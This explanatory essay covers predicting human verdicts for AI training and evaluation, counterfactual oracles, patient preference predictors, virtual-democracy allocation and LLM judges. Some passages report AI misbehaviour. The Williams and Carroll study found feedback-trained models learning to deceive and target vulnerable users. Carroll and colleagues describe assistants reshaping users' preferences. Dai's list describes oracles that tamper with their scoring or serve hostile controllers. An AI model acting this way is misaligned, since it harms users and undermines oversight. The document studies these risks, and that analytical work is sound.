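In return, the company has to take the worse-looking option one time in 20, and then pay up to 20 times the normal score. Reducing the 5% chance to 0.1% makes bad choices rarer but raises the multiplier to 1,000. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) notes that small probabilities lead to highly variable rewards and large worst-case losses. If a machine were trained on these rewards, its training signal would be very noisy.

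Always choosing the option with the best forecast may still work reasonably well. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) describes simulations in which artificial agents quickly learned to report accurately when the choice was partly random. When the option with the best forecast was always chosen, the agents manipulated the forecasts, but the decisions were often surprisingly good.

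Chen and colleagues' 2014 paper proposes avoiding random choices by asking a single expert for a recommendation and rewarding them according to how it turns out. But applying this to an AI that acts on predicted approval would mean rewarding it for the approval it receives afterwards, which would give it a reason to hide information people would dislike, for example by putting the price in small print.

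A coffee agent scored on accuracy has a milder version of the solar problem. It can predict the owner's reaction to the usual brand very well and to a new one badly, so it scores best by predicting that the owner will dislike new brands and never testing them. If the aim is to predict verdicts on proposals, an audit can easily fix this by asking the owner what they think of five coffees, without buying any. The owner can't judge how a coffee tastes without drinking it, though, so such an audit doesn't help if the aim is to predict that judgment.

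### Scoring only the unread answers

If the trouble comes from people reacting to a forecast, a developer can score only the forecasts that nobody reads. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed this for an oracle, an AI that does nothing but answer questions. Their **counterfactual oracle** works as follows:

1. The oracle answers a question.
2. With a small probability, the system hides the answer from everyone. An automatic process waits for the real outcome and scores the answer with a proper rule.
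3. Otherwise, people read the answer, and the oracle gets no reward whatever happens.

The oracle is scored only on cases in which nobody read its answer, so it can't raise its score by influencing readers. Its best policy is to predict what would happen if nobody saw the answer. This is closely related to counterfactual oversight, in which a person is actually consulted only in rare, randomly chosen cases.

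Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network this way to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. If people read a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. For example, a forecast of 6 raised one company's profit from 6 to 7.8 if people read it. The network's error fell to zero when nobody read the forecasts, but not when people did. For that company, an investor would have preferred a forecast of 10.5, the only one that would have come true after people read it.

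The developer wants to know what the owner would decide without the machine's influence, so the useful prediction is usually the one that assumes nobody will read it. But someone still has to collect the owner's decision when the prediction stays hidden. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that an oracle asked whether a medical treatment works will give useful answers only if someone tests the treatment when the answer stays hidden.

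They also warn against hiding one oracle's answer and then putting the same question to a second oracle, because the first might then predict a world in which people read the second one's answer. A comment on Wei Dai's post *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* extends this to separate organisations. If each has its own oracle and hides answers at different times, each oracle will learn from outcomes that the others have influenced.

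Dai, who writes about AI safety, lists several further risks that this design leaves in place:

- **Unfamiliar situations.** The oracle keeps learning, but it may perform very badly while it adjusts to a change.
- **Strange beliefs about its situation.** A very capable oracle might conclude that it is in a simulation whose operators will alter the training signal, and answer in a way that suits them.
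- **Takeover of the reward.** It might predict that a hostile AI or government will come to control its training data, and give answers that help them at its user's expense.
- **Unsafe approximation.** An imperfect prediction of a person could amount to a prediction of a humanlike agent with different values.
- **The wrong aim.** Training might produce a model that pursues something other than a good score on the current question, such as good scores on future ones.

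The second and third risks are speculative and assume an extremely capable oracle. The others could affect much more ordinary predictors, including a shopping agent whose owner has just had a baby.

Dai also changed his mind about one supposed advantage, that a simple, secure comparison with the real answer would leave the oracle nothing to tamper with. In the comments, Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, objected that a physical system has to do the comparing, so a model that seeks a low error might look for ways to interfere with it. The discussion led to the conclusion that training would have to produce a rather unnatural kind of model, one that ignores any influence it has over the correct answer. There was also disagreement about whether ordinary training tends to produce models that seek such influence.

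### Changing the preferences themselves

An AI can influence a person beyond a single decision. In an example from *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, then later tells it to ignore that and order a burger. Even without manipulation, it is unclear which request the assistant should obey. The problem is worse if the developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, since it may have learned that soothing her worries about her health pleases her more than encouraging her to eat well. She may end up satisfied with a result that would have horrified her at the start.

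Carroll and colleagues give a numerical example of a similar case. Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, so he rates the first one −100. Seeing it makes him want them, and he rates each later one +100. The total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three. A system that maximizes the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step will therefore change what he wants if it plans at least three steps ahead. A perfect predictor of his ratings makes this easier to plan.

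Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways to decide which version of a person should judge the system, and found problems with all of them.

| Whose preferences count | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | The system gains by making them easier to please |
| The person's at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| The person's at the start | The system may resist a real change of mind |
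| Those the person would have had without the AI | The AI can't help them develop better ones |
| The person's at each moment, with a ban on changing them | Often little is allowed except doing nothing |
| The person's now, looking only one step ahead | Quick tricks such as clickbait still pay, and the system is less capable |
| One version chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it |
| Every version, each of which must prefer the result to inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

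RLHF, as developers usually apply it to chatbots, comes closest to using people's final preferences, because raters judge an answer after it has influenced them. An agent that submits its plan to its owner before acting on it uses the owner's initial preferences. This removes the reward for changing the owner's preferences to gain approval, but if the owner initially wants to remain a conspiracy theorist, the agent will help prevent any second thoughts.

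Even acting on a person's starting preferences can justify changing that person. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant that serves this ambition will push him to write, but he hates being a poet once he becomes one. Carroll and colleagues doubt that any single definition of the best behaviour will work for people whose preferences change. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people help each other in acceptable ways without such a definition.

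Training language models on users' reactions can teach them to manipulate users, at least simulated ones. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models to earn positive feedback, such as a thumbs up, in simulated versions of everyday uses. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users when doing so improved those users' feedback. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else.

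The experiment shows that a model can learn such tactics in training when they are rewarded, but not how easily real people would fall for them. It also shows how an ordinary check could miss the problem. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a random sample of 20 users will include none of them about two-thirds of the time. A larger sample would include some, but they would rate their conversations highly, so someone else has to read those conversations.

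## Can predictions decide for patients or groups who cannot be asked?

Predictions can help with decisions for people who cannot be asked, but the case for letting them decide alone is weak. Researchers can use models to predict some medical choices about as accurately as a patient's relatives can, and they have built systems that use models of individual people to cast votes on their behalf about who should get donated food. But nobody can check a prediction with an unconscious patient, and even a correct prediction may lack the authority of a choice the person made.

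*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of S, a 26-year-old woman whose heart stopped at home. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on tube feeding. She left no advance directive, a document that records which treatments someone would want if they could no longer decide. Her husband and her parents strongly disagree about what she would have wanted.

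When patients can't make a decision, doctors usually turn to a surrogate, often the next of kin, and ask for a **substituted judgment**, the decision the patient would make if able. Researchers test surrogates' accuracy by asking patients what they would choose in hypothetical scenarios and having the surrogates guess their answers. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) combined 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 151 scenarios, and found that surrogates were right 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient were no more accurate than the default next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't improve accuracy.

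Individual studies vary a great deal. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists a 1997 study of 60 patient-surrogate pairs in which accuracy ranged from 17% to 97% depending on the scenario. Surrogates in that study did better after listening to the patient discuss their values.

An accuracy figure also depends on how much patients agree with each other. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios* compared 200 patients' answers with their surrogates' guesses about four choices after a stroke. The last column below, calculated from the study's results, shows the accuracy of guessing the most common answer for every patient.

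| Choice after a stroke | Surrogates | Most common answer for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Clot-dissolving drug or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% |
| Procedure to remove the clot or the drug | 87% | 90.5% |
| Joining a standard randomised trial or the drug | 74% | 78.5% |
| Joining an adaptive randomised trial or the drug | 49% | 58% |

The surrogates did worse every time. Even their 96% meant little, because nearly all the patients wanted the drug. The surrogates had no way of knowing the most common answer, but a survey could have provided it, and the first predictors were based on that idea.

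### From surveys to simulated patients

*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) proposed what is now called a **patient preference predictor**. A doctor would enter the patient's condition and characteristics, such as age, sex and religion, and the program would report what similar people say they would want. If 90% of them would refuse antibiotics for pneumonia in advanced Alzheimer's disease, the patient probably would too.

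The data for such a program didn't exist, so they tested a crude rule that treats all patients alike. It predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of ending up able to reason, remember and communicate, and doesn't want it otherwise. On the scenarios where they could apply it, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates 78.4%. These scenarios were probably easier than average, which would explain why the surrogates beat their usual 68%.

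Critics objected that S's age and sex are not her reasons for wanting anything, and that a decision made on her behalf should rest on her own values. In response, Earp and colleagues proposed the personalised patient preference predictor (P4) in 2024. The P4 would be a language model fine-tuned on material by or about one patient, which could include medical records, questionnaires, emails, social media posts and purchases, ideally with the patient's advance permission. It would predict which treatment S would want, how strongly, and how much say she would want her family to have. The P4 is a digital twin for medical decisions and shares the weaknesses of other digital twins.

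The P4 is still mostly a proposal. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, say they have not yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype. The National University of Singapore's project page, *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, reports 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype.

### What the tests measured

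The best evidence so far comes from *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke et al., 2025), which used data on 1,811 people in Switzerland from a large survey of older Europeans to predict whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart or breathing stopped. One model used only demographic data, another used information likely to be in a health record, and a third added richer information about personal preferences. All three predicted more accurately than the participants' partners did, and the best was 70.6% accurate. Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, two of the developers, had earlier criticised the P4 proposal.

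*Older adults' medical preferences for the end of life* (Vilpert, Meier and colleagues, 2023) found that 58.6% of 1,430 respondents in the Swiss part of the same survey wanted resuscitation. Always guessing "yes" would therefore be right about 59% of the time, and the model's 70.6% accuracy is roughly 12 percentage points higher. In the same questionnaire, 92.2% would forgo life-prolonging treatment if they were very unlikely to regain mental capacity, so always predicting refusal would be right 92% of the time.

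GPT-4 reached almost the same figure as the Swiss model on a very different task. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* (2026), Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues gave it 28 of a patient's choices between two treatments that differed in expected survival, chance of long-term survival, health limitations and cost. It then predicted the patient's other 20 choices with 70.5% accuracy, compared with 50% for random guessing. Its accuracy was 53% with five examples and 64% with ten.

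However, the 50 patients in this experiment were synthetic. Cheng and colleagues generated them from the answers of real people who had had cancer. A personalised predictor is wanted because preferences differ between individuals, but *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* says it remains unclear whether a language model can follow those differences. It describes the earlier results of about 70% as coming from data in which preferences varied little.

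These percentages can't be ranked because they come from different tests. The Swiss model predicted answers to one real survey question on which people were fairly evenly split, GPT-4 was tested on trade-offs for invented patients, and the 68% for relatives is an average over 151 scenarios, some of them very easy. A fair comparison needs the same patients and questions, as when Starke and colleagues compared their models with partners.

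All of these tests also use hypothetical choices. Earp and colleagues explain in their 2026 paper why it is hard to test predictions against real ones. A patient who has lost capacity can't confirm the prediction, and may die as a result of it. One who recovers may have been changed by the illness, and may answer differently than they would have before. Earp and colleagues suggest also studying people who are close to losing capacity, and comparing their answers with predictions made from older data.

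Such a study would have to allow for patients changing their minds. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* discusses a review that reported that about 30% of patients change their preferences about end-of-life care in unpredictable ways. A predictor could therefore match exactly what a patient said two years ago and still be wrong about what they want now.

Medical records can also mislead. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) notes that Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, which reflects both historical mistrust and cultural differences. A model trained on those records would be more likely to predict that a Black patient wants resuscitation. That is reasonable where the gap reflects what patients want. But the records often leave out the preferences of marginalised patients, and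 the model can't distinguish patients who wanted treatment from those who were never asked.

### Is a correct guess the patient's own decision?

*Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates substituted judgment into a factual question, what the patient would have decided, and a moral claim, that doctors ought to act on the answer. Even a predictor that was always right would help only with the factual question.

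Annoni (2024), in *It is not about autonomy*, argues that respecting a person's autonomy means more than delivering the "right" treatment, because taking part in the decision also matters. In a later article, which Marchegiani (2026) discusses in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Annoni adds that the patient must have expressed the preference through an act of self-determination. If a coffee agent orders what its owner would have ordered, the owner gets the right coffee but hasn't decided anything. Annoni still thinks predictors could be justified in other ways, such as by honouring what was distinctive about the patient or easing the burden on relatives.

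Earp and colleagues accept that autonomy involves more than the right outcome, but reply that a P4 would draw on what the patient said and did, and so keep a connection to the patient's values that a demographic forecast lacks. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* still objects that a forecast, however much personal data it uses, differs in kind from a preference that someone has formed, thought over and authorised others to use.

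Some of this disagreement is about the word "autonomy". *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, a survey of German doctors, distinguishes autonomy as sovereignty (making an informed decision oneself) from autonomy as authenticity (being treated in line with one's own preferences). Neither prediction nor asking the patient's spouse provides sovereignty. Prediction can help with authenticity if it is accurate, though less so for patients whose preferences are unusual for their age or background.

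Annoni's argument therefore gives a hospital no reason to prefer the husband's guess to the machine's, since S makes the decision in neither case. But it does give the hospital a reason not to treat a prediction as consent. If doctors stop tube feeding based on a prediction that S would refuse it, the doctors and family have made that decision and are responsible for it.

Two commentators on the P4, Ballantyne and Style, suggested avoiding this problem by making the prediction earlier. The P4 would draft an advance directive, which the person would then correct and approve while still able to. The person's approval would give the directive its authority, however good or bad the first draft was. People who never wrote a directive might not check one either, but editing a draft is easier than filling in a blank form.

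Designers of a predictor must also choose which decision to predict. Suppose a patient would have refused an injection only because of a morbid fear of needles. Earp and colleagues say a P4 should base its prediction on the patient's deeper values instead of the fear, so their target is closer to the considered decision than to the actual one. This is sensible, but it makes the accuracy figures harder to use. The tests compare predictions with what people say they would choose, so a P4 that correctly discounted the fear of needles would be marked wrong.

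Relatives seem open to using predictors if they keep control over how the decision is made. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had already made decisions for patients, 21 of whom supported using predictors. The other five would not use one because they had decided based on the patient's best interests, without trying to guess what the patient would choose. A major theme was that surrogates should determine how the decision is made, and that this should take priority even over the patient's preferences. Some also worried that hospitals might use predictors to deny expensive care.

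### Unnecessary or unhelpful?

Marchegiani's more practical objection is that a P4 is unnecessary when the patient left relevant evidence and unhelpful when they didn't. In Marchegiani's example, Alice is unconscious and brain damaged after a car crash. Life support might save her, but she would be completely paralysed. A month earlier, she had messaged a close friend that she could think of nothing worse than being paralysed, brain damaged and hooked to a machine.

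Her family could simply read that message. A P4 trained on it might give the right answer, but would leave out the date, the person she was writing to and the long, thoughtful conversation around it. If Alice had never written anything relevant, the P4 would still produce an answer, based on patterns in the general population. Her family could easily mistake this for her own view, especially if it were written in her style.

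Marchegiani considers mixed evidence about a patient's wishes the most realistic case. Suppose Alice spent years in a church that taught that withdrawing life support is a sin, and recently began to doubt this but told only one friend. A model that learns from the frequency of statements would probably predict that she would want to stay on life support, in line with the church's teaching.

Marchegiani proposes a *patient preference retriever* instead. It would search Alice's messages by meaning and show her family what she wrote for and against treatment, with the date and source of each statement. Her family and doctors would interpret the statements. Marchegiani concedes that this is worse for privacy, since the search could reveal an affair or expose private details about friends who never consented to it.

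The dilemma leaves out the many cases where a patient has left only indirect evidence. Alice might have made 50 remarks about pain, independence and her grandmother's nursing home, none of which settles the question alone. A model might combine them better than a grieving family could. Marchegiani accepts that it is an open question how accurate a P4 would be without direct evidence, but says it would probably have to outperform a retriever by a wide margin to make up for being so opaque.

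A retriever also makes predictions. Marchegiani's mock-up of the search results lists Alice's registration as an organ donor as evidence against life support, and an email saying "My faith is a big part of who I am" as evidence for it. Neither mentions life support, so sorting them this way relies on generalisations about donors and believers, which is what Marchegiani objects to in the P4. The family can at least see these generalisations and reject them.

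Earp and colleagues (2026) reply to earlier criticism of the P4, including 15 commentaries in one journal, but don't directly address Marchegiani's dilemma. They mainly argue that a P4 should be compared with current practice. People, like language models, are sensitive to how a question is worded. A fine-tuned model may fall back on majority opinion, but how often it does depends on the training and can be tested. The paper also describes a hypothetical P4 that supports its forecast with a dated email in which the patient said he would never want to live as a friend's father did after a stroke. Citing the email comes close to retrieval, and a system that both predicted and retrieved would avoid much of Marchegiani's objection.

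Earp and colleagues are less convincing about pressure on families. They say that using the P4 should be optional and that relatives and doctors should remain responsible. An anonymous reviewer of the paper replied that relatives could feel obliged to follow even a voluntary tool. Earp and colleagues agree that this is a risk and propose small, controlled trials to look for it.

The case for a P4 is strongest for patients who have no relative or anyone else to guess what they would want. Without a prediction, their preferences may not affect the decision at all.

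### Voting by prediction

Groups face a similar problem when they have too many decisions to vote on. In **virtual democracy**, a system learns a model of each participant's preferences, predicts how each would vote on a new case, and combines the predicted votes. In 2018, Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues built such a system for dilemmas involving self-driving cars, using answers from 1.3 million people on the Moral Machine website.

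Suppose a food charity has one van of food and four places that could take it. Three people, Ana, Ben and Cara, have each answered a few dozen questions about earlier deliveries. From their answers, the system has learned that all three add one point to a place's score for each point of need, but subtract different amounts for each minute of driving: 0.5 for Ana, 0.4 for Ben and 0.1 for Cara.

| Recipient | Need | Minutes | Ana | Ben | Cara | Borda points |
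|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shelter | 4 | 5 | 1.5 | 2 | 3.5 | 3 + 3 + 0 = 6 |
| School | 9 | 20 | −1 | 1 | 7 | 2 + 2 + 3 = 7 |
| Pantry | 8 | 25 | −4.5 | −2 | 5.5 | 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 |
| Clinic | 7 | 30 | −8 | −5 | 4 | 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 |

If each person votes for their favourite, the shelter wins by two votes to one. The Borda count gives three points to each voter's first choice, two to their second, one to their third and none to their last. The school then wins by seven points to six, because nobody ranks it below second. The predictions are the same in both cases, so whoever picks the voting rule decides where the food goes.

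The rules also differ in how sensitive they are to bad predictions. Suppose Ben would subtract 0.3 points per minute, not the predicted 0.4. He would then slightly prefer the school, and the winner by first choices would switch from the shelter to the school. Under the Borda count, the school wins either way. Anson Kahng and colleagues proved more generally in 2019 that the Borda count is robust to errors in the predicted preferences, while rules that always follow the majority's preference between each pair of options are not.

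Borda has a weakness too, because whoever draws up the list of candidates has some power over the result. If someone takes the pantry and the clinic off the list, the shelter beats the school by two points to one, even though neither the pantry nor the clinic could have won.

*WeBuildAI*, which Min Kyung Lee and colleagues published in 2019, applied virtual democracy at 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh. A small group of donors, volunteers, staff and recipient organisations compared pairs of possible recipients that differed in things like distance, poverty and the time since their last donation. The researchers fitted a model to each person's answers. Participants could also write their own scoring rule, then choose whether the rule or the fitted model represented them better. For each donation, the chosen rules and models ranked the possible recipients, and a Borda count combined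 the rankings into recommendations for the staff member who assigned the delivery.

Participants felt confident that their models represented their beliefs. Lee and colleagues report that the system improved both the fairness of the process and the distribution of donations. It also revealed inconsistencies in how the charity's staff had made decisions. The participants had helped build the system, so they may have judged it more favorably than an outsider would.

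### Who gets the kidney?

Researchers have studied kidney allocation more closely than any other case. In a kidney exchange, patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. An algorithm looks for the set of swaps that produces the most transplants, and often finds several that are equally good.

Rachel Freedman and colleagues used public opinion to break ties when allocating kidneys. They first asked people which facts about a patient ought to count. They then had a few hundred online participants compare eight imaginary patients, who were young or old, drank rarely or heavily, and were otherwise healthy or had a history of cancer. They used the answers to calculate a priority score for each type of patient. In simulations, breaking ties with these scores changed who got a kidney, but the exact scores hardly mattered beyond the order in which they ranked the types. The method merged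 everyone's answers into one set of scores, as a reward model does, so it was not quite virtual democracy.

Virtual democracy needs a separate model of each voter, and simple models seem better at this than language models. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) fitted a small neural network to 20 of each respondent's choices. The network predicted their other choices with 82% accuracy when respondents had to choose a patient, and 76% when they could also remain undecided. Language models that saw the same 20 examples improved little or not at all.

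### People change their answers

Anyone who fits a model to one session of answers assumes that people would answer the same way next week. Kyle Boerstler, Vijay Keswani and colleagues tested this assumption in 2024. In ten sessions over two weeks, they asked people the same questions about who should get a kidney, changing only the order. On the controversial cases, participants changed their answers 10 to 18% of the time on average, and more often when they found the decision hard or took longer over it.

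This matters most when a vote is close. Suppose each of three voters has a 15% chance of answering differently on another day. The chance that at least one changes their answer is 1 − 0.85³, or about 39%, and in a two-to-one vote, one changed answer can send the kidney to someone else. In a large electorate such changes mostly cancel out, unless many people change their answers in the same way, for instance after a news story about a patient.

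The models can also misrepresent how people reason. Keswani and colleagues interviewed 20 people in 2025 about how they would allocate kidneys. The participants used various shortcuts to simplify the decisions, some changed their minds as they talked, and some lacked confidence in their choices because they wanted more information. A standard model represents the decision as a weighted sum, which leaves out most of this.

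For example, one voter might care whether a patient has young children but not how many. A weighted sum fitted to this voter's answers would add points for each child, so a patient with four children could rank above a slightly younger one with two, even though the voter would have picked the younger patient. The model could still score well on average, since most patients don't have four children.

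In a paper for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, Cyrus Cousins and colleagues designed models that come closer to how people describe their thinking. The models first learn a rule for each fact, such as "any number of children counts the same", and then combine the facts into a choice. On kidney decisions, they matched or beat the accuracy of earlier models, and a voter can read the rules and object to them. Matching someone's choices still doesn't prove that the person reasons that way.

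### Whose votes, and with what authority?

Someone also has to choose the voters. Lee and colleagues chose people with a stake in the food deliveries and let them decide how much weight each group's votes should get. These participants gave the most weight to the charity's staff. Freedman and colleagues asked members of the public, few of whom will ever need a kidney. Patients on dialysis or transplant surgeons might well have given different answers. Moral Machine's respondents were people who happened to come across the website.

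The choice of which facts to put on the form matters just as much. No voter's model can use a patient's drinking if the form leaves it out. If the form includes it, a heavy drinker may be denied a kidney because strangers disapprove, and modeling those strangers more accurately would not make that fairer. A hospital might reasonably rule out some considerations no matter how many people would vote for them.

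Even with the right voters and facts, a predicted vote lacks some of the authority of a real one. People can listen to each other before they vote, change sides, or refuse to take part, which they can't do when a model fitted months earlier predicts their votes. Countries don't replace elections with opinion polls, even very accurate ones, partly because the losers accept the result more readily when they have had their say. Annoni's point about patients applies here too, because voting is something people do, and the system has only predicted what they would have done.

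On the other hand, the charity would never have held a real vote on each donation. Before *WeBuildAI*, its staff decided where each donation went, and the donors, volunteers and recipients had no vote. Predicting how these people would vote gives them more influence than they had before.

The most defensible arrangement is probably for people to vote on the system themselves and let the predictions decide individual cases. Participants would approve the list of voters, the facts and the voting rule. They would also inspect their own models and be free to correct or withdraw them. These steps give the predictions some authority, much as a patient's approval would give authority to a directive drafted by a P4. Members of a group, unlike S, can also see where the food went and demand a different rule.

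## Can predicted human verdicts be used to evaluate AI?

Predicted human verdicts can be used to evaluate AI, especially to estimate how often people would approve of what a system does, as long as people still judge a random sample of cases themselves. Language models already give many of these verdicts, but how closely their verdicts match people's depends heavily on the task. Statistical methods can correct for the mismatch or limit it, but they all treat people's verdicts as the standard, so they can't show whether the people were right.

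*Prediction-Augmented Evaluation Systems* (Ozzie Gooen, 2018) proposed **prediction-augmented evaluation** for cases where evaluating every item would be too expensive. Forecasters predict the result for every item, a trusted evaluator then examines a few items at random, and the organisers score the forecasts on those. The forecasters don't know which items the evaluator will examine, so they have a reason to take care over all of them. The method is the same as counterfactual oversight, except that people use the predictions to evaluate choices instead of to make them.

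Gooen also considered letting the evaluator challenge the most doubtful forecasts instead of random ones. That might be more efficient, but forecasters would then concentrate on the items they expected the evaluator to challenge.

### Predicting a researcher's conclusions

In one experiment, forecasters predicted the verdicts of Elizabeth Van Nostrand, a researcher known for spot-checking the claims in books. She took ten claims from a history of the Industrial Revolution, such as that Britain's legal climate had favoured industry more than continental Europe's, and spent three minutes on a first estimate of how accurate each one was. The forecasters predicted what she would conclude after about 45 minutes of research per claim. She then spent six hours researching eight of the claims, selected at random.

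The first group of forecasters was 19 people from a mailing list about forecasting experiments. Many had joined the list through events linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, so they were fairly close to Van Nostrand's own community. The second group was crowdworkers hired through an online platform.

The first group's combined forecast scored about as well as giving a 70% chance to something that then happens. The crowdworkers' forecast and Van Nostrand's three-minute estimates both scored about as badly as giving it a 5% chance. (The comparison is rough, because everyone was predicting a whole range of probabilities.)

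The organisers also measured how much each group improved on Van Nostrand's three-minute estimates, relative to its cost. The first group achieved 72% as much improvement per unit of cost as she did. It cost about 20% more per question, which implies that it achieved roughly 86% of her improvement. The crowdworkers' forecasts were worse than her three-minute estimates by this measure.

Asking the evaluator would therefore have been cheaper. The scheme could still be worthwhile if she had no more time to sell, or if the forecasts were much cheaper, for example if a forecaster provided 10% of the value for 1% of the cost.

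The organisers describe the project as an exploration, not a rigorous experiment. They added the crowdworkers only after the first group had finished, and didn't tell the crowdworkers whose conclusions they were predicting. Before reaching her conclusions, Van Nostrand read the forecasters' sources and arguments with the probabilities removed, so the forecasters may have influenced the conclusions they were predicting. The organisers also left their own time out of the costs.

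One reader objected that forecasters had to predict Van Nostrand's full range of uncertainty, but the measure depended only on how much probability they put near the middle of it. If she ended up very unsure about a claim, a forecaster who predicted this correctly would do worse than one who confidently named the midpoint. The reader suggested measuring how closely the forecaster's range matched hers. One of the organisers replied that they had treated her conclusion as an estimate of the truth, so value depended on closeness to it, and that the cost figures weren't the main point.

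### Language models as judges

Gooen suggested that machines might learn to make such forecasts once people had made enough of them. Developers have mostly skipped that step and asked general-purpose language models for verdicts. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) defines a **language model judge** as a function

ŷ = J(x, C)

where x is the thing to evaluate, C is the context the judge receives, such as instructions, and ŷ is the verdict. Developers use these verdicts to compare models, to filter training data and to train reward models.

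*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) describes LLM judges that pick the better of two answers and LLM judges that score one answer at a time. Comparing pairs scales poorly because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems. Single scores can miss small differences between answers and may shift if the judge model changes.

Developers usually ask an AI judge which answer is better, not which one people would prefer. But when they use its verdict in place of a person's, it serves as a prediction of the human verdict, and the natural test is how often people agree with it.

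Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges in March and April 2026 and collected about 541,000 verdicts. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers that human experts had compared, the judges agreed with the experts 79% to 85% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck, was only 0.38 to 0.51. Its formula is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

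so 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

Norman and colleagues attribute the gap between 85% agreement and the lower kappa to chance agreement, but this explains only part of it. If "first", "second" and "tie" are equally common, chance agreement is a third, and 85% agreement gives a kappa of about 0.78, which is still higher than the reported one. However, the 85% leaves out every comparison that people called a tie, while kappa appears to include them. The judges probably did much worse on ties. This would matter to the developer of a purchasing agent if many of the agent's purchases are neither better nor worse than the alternative.

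The table shows five of the judges. JudgeBench, in the fourth column, uses questions with objectively correct answers. Position bias is how far a judge's rate of choosing the first answer is from 50% when it sees every pair in both orders.

| Judge | Agreement with people, ties excluded | Kappa with people's preferences | Kappa with correct answers | Position bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.04 |
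| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85% | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5.4 | 84% | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81% | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.19 |

Claude Opus 4.6 was much better at recognising correct answers than at predicting people's preferences. Some of that difference arises because people disagree with each other about preferences. Llama 3.3 ranked fifth of the 21 judges on preferences and twentieth on correctness, so a judge's rank on one kind of task is a weak predictor of its rank on another.

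Qwen 3 8B had the largest position bias, yet it gave almost exactly the same verdicts when asked again, so it repeated the same errors. None of the 21 judges showed more than a slight preference for longer answers, which earlier judges favoured. But Norman and colleagues used a single set of instructions and turned off built-in reasoning in models that have it, so results could differ with other setups. *Metric Match* (2026) also lists self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own output, among the known failures. A company that uses the same model to shop and to grade the shopping should check for this.

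An AI judge that often agrees with people may still weigh factors differently. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *XChoice*, fitted the same formula to how 4,307 Americans divided up their day and to language models' predictions of how similar people would. The models, now fairly old, often gave factors such as race and marriage different weights than people's real choices did, sometimes in the opposite direction.

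### Correcting 10,000 verdicts with 200 audits

A biased judge can still be useful if a developer measures its errors. Suppose a company wants to know what share of its coffee agents' last 10,000 purchases the owners would approve. A predictor approves 90% of them. The company then asks the owners about 200 purchases at random, with these results:

| | Owner approves | Owner rejects |
|---|---|---|
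| Predictor approves | 164 (82%) | 16 (8%) |
| Predictor rejects | 4 (2%) | 16 (8%) |

The predictor wrongly approved 8% of the audited purchases and wrongly rejected 2%, so its approval rate is about 6 points too high. The corrected estimate is 90% − 6% = 84%. This method is called **prediction-powered inference**, and in general

estimate = average prediction over all cases + average of (human verdict − prediction) over the audits

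The audits alone also give 84%, but with a wider margin of error. At the usual 95% level, the margins are:

- audits alone: 1.96 × √(0.84 × 0.16 / 200) = 5.1 points
- audits and predictions: 1.96 × √((0.10 − 0.06²) / 200) = 4.3 points

The 0.10 is the share of audits in which owner and predictor disagreed, and the 0.06 is the average correction. Having only 10,000 predictions adds almost nothing to the margin of error. The predictions help correct for a random sample that happens to contain unusually many good purchases. If the predictor approved 94% of the audited purchases but only 90% of all purchases, the sample was probably better than average, and the formula adjusts for that.

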